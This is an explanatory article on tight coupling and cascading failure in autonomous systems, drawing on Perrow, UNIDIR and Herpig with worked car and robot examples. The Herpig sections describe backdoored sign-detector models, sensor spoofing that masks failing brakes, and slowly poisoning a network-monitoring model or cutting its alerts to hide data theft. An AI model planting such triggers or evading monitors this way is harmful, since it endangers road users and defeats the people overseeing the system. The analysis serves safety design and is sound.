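# Tightly coupled components and cascading failure in autonomous systems

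## Components, coupling and cascades: the basic terms

An autonomous system is a machine or program that takes in information about its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out without a person directing each step. Driverless cars, delivery drones, warehouse robots and some weapons are examples. Each consists of components, which are parts with their own inputs and outputs, such as a camera, a program that finds pedestrians in the camera's images, and a brake. Most components take their input from another component and can do little to check it. One component's wrong output then becomes the next one's wrong input, and the sequence can end in a harmful action even though most of the parts worked as designed. A cascade is a sequence in which one component's failure causes others to fail.

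How far a cascade spreads depends a good deal on slack, which is spare time, spare capacity or another way of doing the job. Slack gives a later component or a person the chance to absorb a disturbance. Two parts are tightly coupled when the link between them has no slack. The idea of tight coupling comes from sociological work on nuclear and chemical accidents, and the vocabulary of faults and failures comes from computer engineering.

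### From sensor to brake

The driverless car is the usual example. The classic design has seven stages, though some developers combine several of them into one large neural network (a program that learns its behaviour from examples).

| Stage | What it does | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Cameras, radar and lidar (a laser range-finder) measure the surroundings | Images and distance readings |
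| Detection | Finds and classifies the objects in a single snapshot | A list of objects, each with a label, a position and a confidence score |
| Tracking | Matches detections from one snapshot to the next | Objects with a speed and a heading |
| Prediction | Estimates where each tracked object will be in the next few seconds | Likely paths, often with probabilities |
| Planning | Chooses a route and speed that avoid those paths | A trajectory: where the car should be, and when |
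| Control | Compares the trajectory with the car's actual motion | Commands for steering, throttle and brakes |
| Actuation | Motors and valves turn the commands into force | Movement of the car |

Each hand-over discards information. In this arrangement, the planner receives only a short list of objects and their expected paths, not an image. If the detector labels a cyclist as a signpost, the later stages use that label, and the prediction stage will correctly, given that label, predict that the object will stay still. If the detector leaves an object off its list, every later stage lacks it too, unless another sensor supplies it by a separate route. The last row also feeds the first, because the car's movement changes what its sensors pick up next. Engineers call this a closed loop.

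### Fault, error, failure and attack

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines fault, error and failure separately, though people use them almost interchangeably in everyday speech. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error, or what investigators judge to be the cause.

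Suppose the routine that a car's detector uses to convert image positions into distances contains a programming mistake that matters only on steep hills. The mistake is a fault, and it is dormant on flat ground. On the first steep hill, the routine computes a wrong distance, and that wrong value in the detector's memory is an error. The detector fails when it passes the value to the tracker, but the car has not failed yet and may not.

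The part of this scheme most important to cascades is the step from one component to the next. Avižienis and colleagues write that when component B receives service from component A, the failure of A appears to B as an external fault. The chain of fault, error and failure then starts again inside B. The same event is therefore a failure of the detector and a fault for the tracker, so any mention of a failure must specify which component failed.

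Many errors never reach the system's output. An incorrect value may describe a parked van on the far side of the road that the planner never needs to consider, or a new measurement may overwrite the value. Redundancy, planned or unplanned, can also stop an error. When a later component keeps an error from reaching the output, that component masks the error.

Masking is easier when the failure is visible. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish signalled failures, which come with a warning, from unsignalled ones, and content failures (wrong information) from timing failures (information that arrives too early or too late). If a detector stops sending data, the tracker can react to the gap, but if the detector sends a well-formed list on time with one pedestrian missing, the tracker has nothing to react to.

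In the same taxonomy, an attack is a malicious external fault, distinguished from other external faults by the purpose of the person behind it. (Most people would call this intent, but the taxonomy uses that word for whether someone without malice acted deliberately or by mistake.) Mud on a stop sign and a sticker designed to fool a camera may produce the same error in the same detector. Both need a vulnerability, which the taxonomy defines as an internal fault that lets an external one do harm. Avižienis and colleagues compare an intrusion attempt with a physical disturbance that "exploits" missing shielding, and give the example of someone heating a memory chip with a hairdryer to cause errors that make a security breach possible. The resulting errors can spread through later components in the same way whether or not there was an attack, but an attacker can make this more likely by choosing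 the moment and the input, looking for errors that nothing downstream will mask.

One objection to basing the taxonomy on faults is that accidents can happen without any broken part. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) points out that components which all work as they should can still interact in unsafe ways. The taxonomy partly answers this objection by measuring failure against the system's purpose and allowing that the written specification may itself contain the fault. On that reading, if two components each meet their specification but together steer a car into a wall, they have exposed a fault in the specification. This is consistent, but investigators may recognise the fault only afterwards and may disagree about where it was.

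### Perrow's two dimensions

In 1979, Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, was asked for a position paper on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. This led him to study why some systems absorb failures and others don't. In *Normal Accidents* (1984, new edition 1999), he argued that the difference depends more on two properties of the system than on the quality of its parts or operators.

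The first property concerns how components interact. Linear interactions follow the expected production sequence or are at least easy to see. A crane operator who sees a cable give way above a boiler knows what will happen next, even though nobody planned it. Complex interactions are those that no one designed, or that someone designed and everyone has since forgotten. Perrow's example is the Dauntless Colocotronis, a tanker that scraped a submerged wreck on the Mississippi. The gash happened to open where a cargo tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, leaked past the packing around a shaft into the engine room, evaporated there and exploded. The cargo tank and engine room had no working connection and interacted only because they were close together.

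A system with many such possibilities has high interactive complexity. Perrow lists several signs of it besides proximity, including feedback loops, controls that affect one another, components that share a connection, indirect information about what is going on, and limited understanding of the process. He notes that the great majority of interactions in every system are linear, so complexity is a matter of degree. He also distinguishes complexity from sophistication, classing a factory for F-16 fighters as largely linear and a university as complex.

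The second property is coupling. Perrow's shortest definition of tight coupling is "no slack or buffer or give between two items". The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) later applied this phrase to weapons in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016). Perrow's book gives a fuller list of characteristics, which the right-hand column below applies to a car.

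| Mark | Tight coupling | Loose coupling | In a driverless car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | The process cannot wait | The process can stand by | The car covers ground while its software computes |
| Sequence | Fixed | People can change the order | Tracking cannot start before detection |
| Ways to the goal | One | Several | Only one lane is free |
| Slack | Little, in supplies, equipment or staff | Waste costs little | The car ahead is close |
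| Buffers and substitutes | Only those that designers built in | Also those that turn up by luck | A second sensor helps only if the maker fitted one |

The last row may be the most important for machines that run without people. In loosely coupled systems, staff can often recover from a failure with whatever is at hand. Even at Three Mile Island, a tightly coupled plant, operators kept coolant moving with two pumps not designed for cooling a core; one soon failed and the other ran for days. A driverless car with no one on board has nobody to improvise, so it has only the recovery aids its designers thought of in advance.

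Perrow treats the two properties as independent, and his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, written around 2001, gives examples of each combination. A dam is linear but tightly coupled, because anyone can understand the failure of one part but nothing can stop it from bringing down the next. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because another teacher can stand in for an absent one and a mistaken decision can wait or be reversed. Most manufacturing is linear and loosely coupled, while nuclear plants are complex and tightly coupled. Dulac and colleagues instead hold that tightly coupled design leads to interactive complexity. That seems plausible for software-heavy machines, where designers often get speed by linking parts directly, but the dam shows that it isn't true of every system.

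Perrow's later summary, *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), attributes the unexpected interaction of failures to complexity and the cascade that follows to tight coupling. A cascade therefore does not need complexity, since even a fully understood chain can cascade if it leaves no time to intervene.

Perrow distinguishes component failure accidents from system accidents. In a component failure accident, a part fails and the consequences follow a path that designers could foresee, as when a dam gives way. In a system accident, two or more failures, each perhaps trivial, interact in a way that nobody foresaw. Perrow thinks system accidents are rare and component failure accidents vastly more common. He does not count Bhopal, Chernobyl or the Challenger space shuttle as system accidents, because people made large, avoidable mistakes in all of them. He calls system accidents "normal" because he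 thinks they are inevitable, however infrequent, in complex, tightly coupled systems. Dulac and colleagues reject this conclusion as too pessimistic.

### Three Mile Island

The accident behind the theory began at about four in the morning on 28 March 1979. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* (2022), pumps in the non-nuclear part of the plant stopped sending water to the steam generators. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as intended. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve correctly opened to lower it but then stuck open.

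Instruments in the control room indicated that the relief valve had closed, so the staff did not know that cooling water was escaping as steam. The vessel around the core had no water-level gauge because it was always full in normal operation. The staff inferred its level from another tank, the pressurizer, which read high. As pressure fell, the main coolant pumps began to vibrate, and the staff switched them off. They also cut back the emergency water to keep it from filling the pressurizer completely. The core then overheated, and more than half of it melted.

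Perrow counts four failures in this sequence. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and operators could easily have handled any one alone. The decisive failure was what Avižienis and colleagues call unsignalled, because the valve failed while the panel showed it working normally. The operators were in the same position as a planner that receives a list of objects that is well formed and on time but false.

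The two accounts disagree about blame. The Regulatory Commission lists worker errors among the causes, along with equipment malfunctions and design problems. Perrow replies that the operators cut back the emergency water because they had been trained to. Both can be right about the facts. The operators responded correctly to the state their instruments showed, but this was the wrong action because the plant was in a different state. The same will be true of most components in the middle of a cascade.

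### What software engineers mean by coupling

Writing about autonomous systems often uses coupling in another sense, taken from software engineering, where it means dependence between modules, the separate units of a program. *A Unified Framework For Coupling Measurement In Object Oriented Systems* traces the term to Stevens and co-workers, who in 1974 defined coupling as a measure of "the strength of association established by a connection from one module to another". In *Coupling* (2022), the programmer Kent Beck gives a more practical definition, in which two elements are coupled with respect to a particular change if changing one makes it necessary to change the other. Beck recounts that Edward Yourdon and Larry Constantine arrived at the idea by asking why some programs were so expensive, and found that in those programs a change in one place forced changes elsewhere.

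Coupling in Beck's sense concerns the cost of editing a program, while Perrow's sense concerns accidents in a running system. Components can be loosely coupled in one sense and tightly coupled in the other. Suppose a detector and a planner communicate through a simple, stable message format, so that engineers can replace the detector with another company's product without changing the planner. The two are loosely coupled in Beck's sense. On the road, however, the planner may have only a tenth of a second to act on each message and no second source to compare it with, which makes the coupling very tight in Perrow's sense. The reverse can happen when a planner shares a data format with an office tool for replaying old test drives. Renaming one field means editing both, so they are coupled in Beck's sense, but the tool never runs in the car, and nobody is harmed if it crashes.

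Chen and Törngren propose a measure of "operational coupling" for embedded control systems, the computers inside machines. Many older measures cover only how pieces of code refer to one another, but this one includes communication and synchronization between modules. Synchronization is close to Perrow's concern because it covers one part waiting for another at run time. However, counting links between modules doesn't show how many seconds are available for recovery on the road.

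The word "module" causes a similar confusion. Perrow recommends modular design because it loosens coupling, and by modules he means units that contain their own failures. Dividing a program into modules makes it easier to write and test, but doesn't by itself stop a bad value in one module from reaching the next. Perrow's sense of coupling is the relevant one for cascades.

### Cascades and common causes

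In a common-cause failure, several components fail because of one shared cause, without any of them having brought down another. In a car, low sun can blind two cameras at once, and a drop in supply voltage can disable both a radar and a lidar. Avižienis and colleagues give the example of a burst of electromagnetic radiation that produces errors in more than one component simultaneously. *Normal Accidents* adds that the environment acts as a shared cause in even the most linear system, since it affects many components at once.

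When two linked components fail, the failure cascaded from the first to the second if the second would have kept working with the link cut. If the second would have failed anyway, the two failures had a shared cause. This distinction determines which remedies can work. A check on the data that passes from radar to planner can stop a cascade at that point, but it cannot restore a lidar that lost power along with the radar. A backup sensor helps when a single sensor fails, but not when the same cause disables both sensors.

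The year 2000 computer problem was a common-cause failure without a cascade. Many machines shared the same weakness in handling dates, and quite a few failed in 2000. Perrow notes in *Accidents, Normal* that the failures stayed isolated, so a broken cash machine did not bring down a power plant. He took this as evidence that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. Real accidents often mix the two patterns. A voltage drop that disables both radar and lidar is a common cause, and the failure starts to cascade if the planner then treats the missing readings as an empty road.

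"Common mode" is easily confused with "common cause", but it describes what failures look like rather than where they came from. Avižienis and colleagues use "common-mode failure" for failures that result from similar errors, which the system's checks cannot tell apart. Faults with a common cause generally lead to such errors, and independent faults occasionally do too.

### One missed detection in two machines

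The same fault can be harmless in one machine and fatal in another. The figures in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, but the physics relating them is ordinary. Suppose a detector misses an obstacle for the first second it is in range, then detects it. During that second, the tracker, predictor and planner receive no information about the obstacle, so the machine holds its speed.

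The time a machine can afford to lose is

slack = (d − v·t − v²/2a) / v

where d is the distance at which the obstacle first comes into range, v the speed, t the delay between detection and braking, and a the deceleration. The two subtracted terms are the distance the machine covers before the brakes act and the distance it needs to stop once they do.

A warehouse robot moves at 1 metre per second, and the obstacle comes into range at 10 metres. The robot has a delay of half a second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 1 metre to stop and has 9 seconds of slack. The missed second uses up a ninth of that slack. The robot can also halt when the detector's confidence is low, turn its camera, look again or call for a person, none of which the formula includes. Standing still is a safe state for the robot, meaning a condition its designers chose for it to enter when something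 is wrong.

The car travels at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) with the same half-second delay, and it brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The obstacle comes into range at 110 metres. The car needs 90 metres to stop, 15 before the brakes act and 75 while they do, which leaves a margin of 20 metres, or two thirds of a second. In the missed second the car travels 30 metres. It therefore hits the obstacle at about 11 metres per second (roughly 40 km/h), even though it brakes as hard as it can and its control and brakes work flawlessly.

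The difference closely matches Perrow's marks of coupling. Unlike the car, the robot can wait, and it has several ways to reach its shelf. The car's only alternative to braking is to change lanes, and it must rely on the detector that has just missed something to determine whether the next lane is free. Stopping in the middle of a motorway may also cause another collision, so the car's safe state is harder to reach.

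Coupling in this sense depends on the machine's situation as well as its code. If the same car travels at 20 metres per second, with nothing else changed, it needs only about 43 metres to stop. Its slack rises from two thirds of a second to more than three seconds, and it stops well short of the obstacle despite the same missed detection.

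## The cascade scenarios of UNIDIR (2016) and Herpig (2019)

Two policy papers describe how a small fault in an autonomous system could end in serious harm. UNIDIR's 2016 paper covers accidents with autonomous weapons and draws much of its reasoning from Perrow. Sven Herpig's *Securing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), written for the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, covers attacks on machine learning, which is software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Both papers address governments and argue from analogies and imagined cases rather than experiments.

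### UNIDIR's argument about weapons

Diplomats had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a 1980 treaty on conventional weapons. Their main concern was who would be responsible when a machine chose a target in war. UNIDIR thought this overlooked the unintended harm a weapon can do to people, which settling who is to blame doesn't prevent. In *Unintentional risks*, his slides for a UNIDIR event that April, Borrie (2016) had already asked whether anyone had mapped such risks systematically.

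UNIDIR uses "autonomous weapon" to mean a weapon that selects and attacks targets after launch without further human intervention. Because such a weapon is meant to do harm, UNIDIR counts harm as an accident only if it affects unintended people or occurs at an unintended time or place. A weapon that doesn't fire has failed without causing an accident. A weapon can also fail by continuing to operate in a very different way, which operators will probably find harder to notice than a weapon that stops.

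The argument starts from the premise that autonomous weapons will probably be complex and tightly coupled, or will belong to larger systems that are. Components in a complex system share many connections, so when something goes wrong, operators can't easily tell which component is at fault. Because the components are also tightly coupled, a trivial error can grow into a failure of the whole system while operators are still looking for its source.

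According to UNIDIR, operators might not step in because they can't see the interaction at all or because it happens too fast for them to respond. Feedback loops are particularly difficult because operators can't observe them directly and have to infer them from their effects. They are unlikely to do so if the loop lies outside their mental model of the system. UNIDIR's example is again Three Mile Island, where the operators disbelieved some of their instruments because the readings didn't fit what they thought the plant could do.

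Automation can increase the risk of cascading failure because it leaves operators less freedom to correct a minor failure before it becomes a major one, and it further hides interactions between components. UNIDIR notes that operators may leave submersibles and stealthy drones to act alone for long periods because they can't contact them continuously.

An invented example shows what UNIDIR's argument implies, since the paper doesn't follow a single error through a weapon. In it, an armed drone's navigation drifts by 300 metres. The drone therefore places a friendly lorry outside the area where friendly vehicles are supposed to be, and its software raises the probability that the lorry is hostile. The drone moves closer for a better image. The driver sees it and speeds up, and the software treats the acceleration, which the drone's own approach caused, as a further sign of hostility. An operator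 watching the screen sees several indicators that agree, and has no obvious reason to suspect the navigation unless they know that the drone's movements affect those indicators.

Armed forces may also give up slack on purpose. A commander may choose radio silence to preserve surprise, even though an operator then cannot watch the weapon or shut it down. Commanders also would not want a weapon so predictable that the enemy can easily counter it. UNIDIR uses these examples to show that safety competes with other goals. A weapon's coupling can therefore change between missions, depending on whether an operator has a link through which to intervene.

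One problem with the argument is that UNIDIR states its premise in both a weaker and a stronger form. At one point it claims only that at least some autonomous weapons would be complex and tightly coupled, and later that autonomous weapons in general are likely to be. The weaker claim is easier to accept because some autonomous weapons have much more time to act than others. An air-defence gun has seconds to act on an incoming missile, but a submersible that hunts for mines can often stop and wait for hours.

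UNIDIR's historical examples are also mixed. It cites Chernobyl, the loss of two space shuttles and the Deepwater Horizon oil rig to show that disasters happen despite careful design and many safeguards. However, Perrow didn't count Chernobyl or the Challenger shuttle as system accidents. Those two cases may show that organisations with hazardous technology fail, but they are weak evidence that small errors combine in ways nobody could foresee. Three Mile Island is much better evidence for that.

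Finally, Borrie's slides define risk as the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences. UNIDIR describes a mechanism and its consequences but gives no probability.

### Causes and feared outcomes

A diagram in UNIDIR's paper lists possible causes of failure raised at a meeting of experts in April 2016. Some lie in the weapon and its development, such as coding errors, poor design, too little testing and hidden interactions. Others involve its users, who may be poorly trained, have a confusing display, use the weapon in ways its designers didn't plan, or trust the computer too readily (automation bias). An enemy may hack the weapon, jam its signals, feed it false ones (spoofing) or use civilians as shields. The surroundings can change after launch so that the attack is no longer justified. The diagram also includes unintended interactions with other forces' systems, under the label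 "flash war".

Most of these are possible triggers of a cascade. Only the hidden interactions and the "flash war" entry concern how trouble spreads. The machine-learning examples elsewhere in the paper are also triggers. In one, a weapon permitted to attack any unidentified moving vehicle encounters an ambulance or a bus full of civilians. In another, which UNIDIR notes may be apocryphal, developers train a network to recognise tanks and it learns to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. In both cases a single component gives a wrong answer. Whether that answer leads to an attack depends on how the rest of the weapon uses it, which UNIDIR doesn't examine.

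UNIDIR warns of fratricide (attacks on one's own side), civilian casualties and unintended escalation in a crisis. Its example of escalation is a group of machines that begin to keep everyone, including friendly forces, out of an area in pursuit of a goal that nobody gave them or can explain. A single weapon attacking one wrong target is enough to cause fratricide or civilian casualties. Escalation also requires an opponent to mistake the machines' behaviour for a deliberate act and respond to it, so the last part of that cascade depends on decisions by people and governments.

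UNIDIR also doubted that testing would catch such problems in time. Google's driverless cars had by then covered more than two million kilometres on real roads, and the company still wanted much more testing. Developers of such cars combined machine learning with hand-written rules and fail-safes. UNIDIR found it hard to imagine the equivalent for a weapon that chooses its own targets. An army can't test such a weapon in war conditions as extensively as Google tested its cars on roads, and the enemy will look for situations that the tests left out.

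### Is an opaque network tightly coupled?

UNIDIR lists tight coupling among the safety problems of machine learning. It says that these systems "tend to be tightly coupled" because many applications use a single deep learning network, which is largely opaque after training. A deep learning network consists of many layers of simple calculations, with numerical settings that training adjusts. It is opaque in that even its developers can't fully explain why it gives a particular answer.

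This reason doesn't support the claim, because Perrow's tight coupling is a lack of slack, and an opaque system can have plenty of slack. If a museum uses an opaque network to label old photographs and a curator checks the labels a week later, there is ample time to correct a bicycle labelled as a plough, even though nobody knows why the network made the mistake. A transparent system can also be tightly coupled. The rule that fires a car's airbag could be a simple deceleration threshold that any engineer can read, yet nobody can intervene in the few hundredths of a second before the bag inflates. Opacity is closer to Perrow's other property, interactive complexity, because his signs of complexity include limited understanding and indirect information.

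A better argument for UNIDIR's claim would start from the word "single". In a car with separate stages, engineers can insert a check between the detector and the planner, for instance by comparing the detector's list with the radar. If one network turns camera images directly into steering commands, there is no hand-over where they can insert that check. This reduces slack, but the loss comes from combining the stages and would remain even if the network were perfectly understandable. Engineers can still put checks around the network, such as a separate radar that can trigger the brakes, and a combined network can use information that hand-overs discard.

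Opacity does affect whether people can use the available slack. Coupling determines how much time they have before harm occurs, while opacity increases the time they need to work out what is wrong. The warehouse robot described earlier had nine seconds of slack, which is enough to press a stop button but probably not to diagnose a neural network. This hardly matters for the robot, because stopping it is safe and requires no diagnosis. It matters far more for an aircraft in flight or a weapon defending a ship, where switching the system off may be as dangerous as leaving it on.

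### Herpig's attack surface

UNIDIR starts from accidents, while Herpig starts from an attacker. Herpig divides a system's attack surface, meaning all the places where an attacker could interfere, into three parts according to who controls them.

| Part | Who controls it | What an attacker can target | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training environment | The developer | Training data and the unfinished model | Deleting pictures of blue-eyed criminals, so that a face-recognition system lets blue-eyed suspects pass |
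| Deployment environment | Whoever runs the finished system | Sensors, the running model, anything it learns during use, and its output | Making a brake that doesn't work report that the car is slowing |
| Outside world | Neither of them | Physical objects, data from other suppliers, and ready-made models that people share online | Altering a stop sign, or hiding a backdoor in a model that others download |

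A backdoor is a model's hidden response to an input an attacker has chosen. The model works normally until that input appears, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

The point of attack largely determines how far the damage reaches. Tampering with one car's sensor affects that car, altering a sign affects the cars that pass it, and altering training data can affect every car that uses the resulting model. Operators can't undo a compromise made during training, and it can last a long time because developers may rarely or never retrain the model. When many cars fail because they share such a flaw, the failures have a common cause rather than cascading from one car to another.

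Herpig (2019) writes that if several models rely on each other for decisions, compromising one might automatically lead the later ones to wrong decisions, unless there are special safeguards. Suppose a face-recognition model at an airport misidentifies a stranger as a frequent traveller. A second model scores how thoroughly each passenger should be searched, and gives frequent travellers a low score. A third opens the gate for anyone with a low score. The attacker has to fool only the first model, because the other two respond correctly to the input they receive.

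Herpig also uses "cascading effects" for a slightly different case, in which an attacker manipulates the digital assistant on a phone to reach the owner's email. The attack spreads through the assistant's access to the email program and need not involve any wrong data. A plausibility check on incoming data might protect the airport's second model, but protecting the email requires limits on what the assistant may open.

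### The stop-sign detector

Herpig illustrates the attack surface with two cases, calling both "very simplistic". The first is a model that recognises stop signs and operates a car's brakes. A company photographs traffic signs or buys the pictures from a supplier. Its staff label each picture "stop sign" or "no stop sign", train the model on them and install it in a car. On the road, a camera sends images to the model, which signals the brakes when it recognises a stop sign. A sensor in the brakes then reports the car's speed to the model, which keeps adjusting the braking so the car stops in the right place.

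An attacker can interfere almost anywhere along this path, including the pictures, the labels, the sign at the roadside, the camera and the brakes. The speed sensor may be the most interesting target, because tampering with it can cause a failure even when the model has recognised the sign correctly. Herpig mentions elsewhere that an attacker could make a faulty brake report deceleration, but he doesn't work out the consequences.

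Some invented figures show the effect. A car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) recognises a stop sign 30 metres ahead. To stop at the line it must slow by 3.75 metres per second squared. Suppose an attacker has halved the braking force and made the sensor report the speed the car would have at full force. The model receives exactly the numbers it should receive if all is well, so it makes no correction. At the line the reported speed is zero. The true speed is

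v = √(15² − 2 × 1.875 × 30) ≈ 10.6 metres per second

or about 38 km/h. With an honest sensor, the same weak brakes would have caused a visible gap between the planned and the actual speed, and the model could have braked harder. The feedback that normally corrects errors has concealed one.

The same thing can happen without an attacker if a worn brake and a faulty sensor coincide. Herpig's only cited source for sensor tampering is a newspaper report on the crash of Air France flight 447, which was an accident.

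### The network monitor

In Herpig's second case, a company installs a model that monitors its computer network and raises an alarm when the traffic looks unusual. The model learns what is normal while in use, without prior training. It learns, for example, that 80% of the computers come on before nine on weekday mornings, or that half of them visit a popular news site between one and two in the afternoon. At four o'clock one Saturday morning, every computer comes on at almost the same time and starts sending large amounts of data to the internet. The model detects the irregularity and texts the security staff.

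Herpig describes how an attacker could defeat this gradually. The attacker switches on a few computers on Saturdays at about four, then a few more, until the model has learned to treat this as normal. When the theft begins, the model raises no alarm. As in the car, the system's past affects its later inputs, but here the error stays in the model even after the attacker is removed from the network.

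A quicker method is to disable the computer that sends the text messages. The model then detects the theft correctly, but the staff never receive the alert. They can't tell a broken alarm from a night without a theft unless the system sends regular messages to confirm that it works.

The monitor is much less tightly coupled than the car. Poisoning it may take weeks, which gives the staff time to notice, and its output is only a message that a person can check. A small design change could couple it more tightly. Herpig mentions security tools that cut off all outside communication until someone resolves the incident. If the monitor could do this by itself, an attacker could try to disconnect the company by provoking a false alarm.

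Both cases illustrate the attack surface well, and the stop-sign case shows how errors can pass between a model, a brake and a sensor. But each case contains only one model, so neither illustrates Herpig's claim about models that rely on each other. That claim remains plausible but lacks a worked example.

### How likely is a complete failure?

Herpig notes that the sensors and brakes an attacker might compromise normally belong to a larger set of redundant safety features, so a complete failure is "rather unlikely". Attacks on individual parts would still make the system less robust and probably have a serious effect on its performance. In the stop-sign case, a car that also measured its speed from wheel rotation would detect that the two speed readings disagreed.

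A few pages later Herpig warns that a compromised model "can easily lead to a cascade of automated decisions with high impact". This warning applies to systems without additional safeguards, so it is compatible with his earlier caveat about systems that have them. But he doesn't estimate how many systems have safeguards that would catch this sort of error, so the practical risk remains unclear. The caveat also seems more likely to hold for cars, where engineers have long experience with backup brakes, than for chains of office software, where nobody may have thought of the connection as safety-critical. UNIDIR is much less confident in redundancy and argues that it can cause accidents.

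### Accident and attack compared

UNIDIR (2016) is about accidents and Herpig (2019) is about attacks, but they overlap considerably. UNIDIR's list of causes includes hacking and spoofing. Herpig says that interference can be malicious or accidental and that a robust system must withstand both, although the defences may differ.

The UNIDIR and Herpig scenarios differ in why failure spreads. In UNIDIR's, it spreads through a connection that nobody knows about. In Herpig's, it spreads through a connection that designers created on purpose, because each model acts on the previous one's output without a person or a check in between. Herpig's cascade therefore requires only tight coupling, while UNIDIR's also requires interactive complexity.

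Engineers can draw a diagram of intended connections, find the models that depend on a single source and add a check at each one. In principle, that would deal with much of the problem Herpig describes. It wouldn't deal with the drone whose approach frightened the lorry driver, because that connection runs through the driver and wouldn't appear on a diagram of the software. For hidden interactions like this one, designers have to rely on general precautions, such as lower speeds and longer delays, which help whatever the cause.

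In UNIDIR's scenario, several small things have to go wrong together, which may be very rare by accident. An attacker can make them happen together and can try again after a failure. But an attack, unlike an accident, requires access, knowledge and a motive.

The two papers offer evidence of similar quality. UNIDIR draws analogies from real disasters at nuclear plants and on oil rigs, but these differ from weapons that run on software, and the paper doesn't test how far the comparison holds. Herpig's cases involve the relevant technology but are hypothetical. He cites experiments in which researchers fooled individual models, for instance with altered stop signs, but these support the first step of his cascade better than the later ones.

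### Later papers

In 2017, UNIDIR considered accidents and attacks together in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, where Vignard discussed how autonomous weapons might interact with cyber operations. She noted that two algorithms can each follow their own logic correctly and still produce a harmful result together, which might lead to a "flash conflict". Such a conflict could begin by accident, or an attacker could start it without breaking any component, by creating conditions in which working components interact harmfully.

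Vignard also described a dilemma for armies that buy many autonomous systems. Systems from different suppliers may interact in unexpected ways, even on the same side, and testing every combination would be difficult and expensive. If the systems all run the same code, any vulnerability in it exists in every weapon, which makes common-cause failures more likely. She added that a shared flaw may go unnoticed for longer in autonomous weapons, because their operators are further removed from them.

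Herpig (2020), in *Understanding the Security Implications of the Machine-Learning Supply Chain*, traced the problem to the suppliers of data, software, ready-made models and chips. One of his hypothetical examples begins with pictures of traffic signs for an app that helps learner drivers. Nobody protects the pictures very well, since little depends on them. Later, a company buys them to train the sign detector of a driverless car. A cascade can therefore start before the car exists, with people who don't know they are contributing to it.

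The same paper describes a fuller cascade than either of the 2019 cases. Someone has manipulated a car's sign detector so that it works correctly except when it detects a speed limit sign of 42, which doesn't normally exist, and reports a stop sign instead. In response to this report, the car's main control triggers an emergency brake. Every nearby car with the same detector also brakes, and the erratic braking endangers the cars around them.

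Herpig presents this as an effect of scale, but it combines a common-cause failure with a cascade. The cars with the manipulated detector all fail for the same reason, and the failure then spreads to the drivers behind them, whose own cars are working properly. The scenario also assumes, debatably, that the main control responds to an unexpected stop sign with an emergency brake. A car that checked the detector's report against a map, or slowed down gently, would stop the failure from spreading.

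Repairing such a flaw would take time. For ordinary software, a developer can often correct the faulty lines and send out an update. Herpig writes that developers have to retrain a model with different data and confirm that the new version doesn't have the same problem or a new one. Until then, the vulnerable model stays in use unless the operator withdraws the cars from the road, an option Herpig doesn't discuss.

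Herpig also describes cascades that take years. In one example, someone manipulates a program that advises judges on prison sentences so that it recommends longer terms for a minority. A later version of the program learns from the records of these sentences and recommends longer terms still. Herpig imagines that this could eventually lead to civil unrest. People would have ample time to intervene at every stage, but they may not recognise that anything is wrong. He recommends checking input data and using redundant systems and several independent evaluations. By then he was also more cautious about human approval, which can give an impression of control where there is little.

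In *Known Unknowns*, another UNIDIR study, Holland Michel (2021) traced the problem to the data a weapon collects. An autonomous system works as intended only if those data are complete, accurate and relevant, and resemble the data its developers used. This is difficult in war, where conditions are harsh and change quickly and the enemy interferes, so a system may perform worse in the field than in testing. When UNIDIR released the study, Holland Michel said that all complex weapon systems fail but that the failure modes of autonomous ones are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

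This matters for cascades because the data enter at the start of the chain. If smoke makes a camera image unlike anything in the training data, the detector may pass on a wrong label without signalling a problem. The word "unforeseeable" may be slightly too strong, because Holland Michel himself describes the common types of data problem, and designers can prepare for a type without predicting each case. A system could measure how far an image differs from its training data and slow down or request help when the difference is large, whether the cause is smoke, snow or an enemy's paint.

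## How an error passes from sensor to actuator

A wrong label from a smoky image does harm only if later stages act on it. Each stage can mask an error, pass it on or enlarge it, and its effect on the same error may change from one moment to the next. An invented example traces one small error through the seven stages of the driverless car.

### One bad image

The car is catching up with a cyclist riding straight ahead near the edge of the road. Low sun puts a bright streak across one camera image, and the detector places the cyclist half a metre too close to the car's lane. The car takes ten images a second and the next one is clean, so the detector's error lasts a tenth of a second.

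The tracker compares the new position with the previous one. A jump of half a metre in a tenth of a second corresponds to a sideways speed of 5 metres per second. Trackers rarely rely completely on one measurement, and if this one gives the jump a weight of one fifth, it estimates 1 metre per second. The tracker has masked most of the error but turned a wrong position into a wrong speed, which is more troublesome for the next stage.

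The prediction stage multiplies speed by time. It predicts that in three seconds the cyclist will be 3 metres to the side, in the middle of the car's lane. The half-metre error has grown sixfold, although the prediction stage's arithmetic was correct.

The planner then turns this into a yes-or-no decision. It brakes if the predicted paths cross; otherwise the plan stays the same and the error disappears. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) calls such a stage unstable because a small change near the threshold can change its whole output. A common remedy is hysteresis, which uses one threshold to switch on and a different one to switch off. Larwood and colleagues point out that a stage with hysteresis can damp the instability of the stage before it, while several unstable stages in a row may amplify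 it. They offer this as a way of analysing designs and haven't measured these effects.

A planner could also wait until a conflict has lasted for three images. That would mask this error, because the clean images soon bring the estimated speed back to zero, but it would also delay the response by a fifth of a second whenever a cyclist really swerved.

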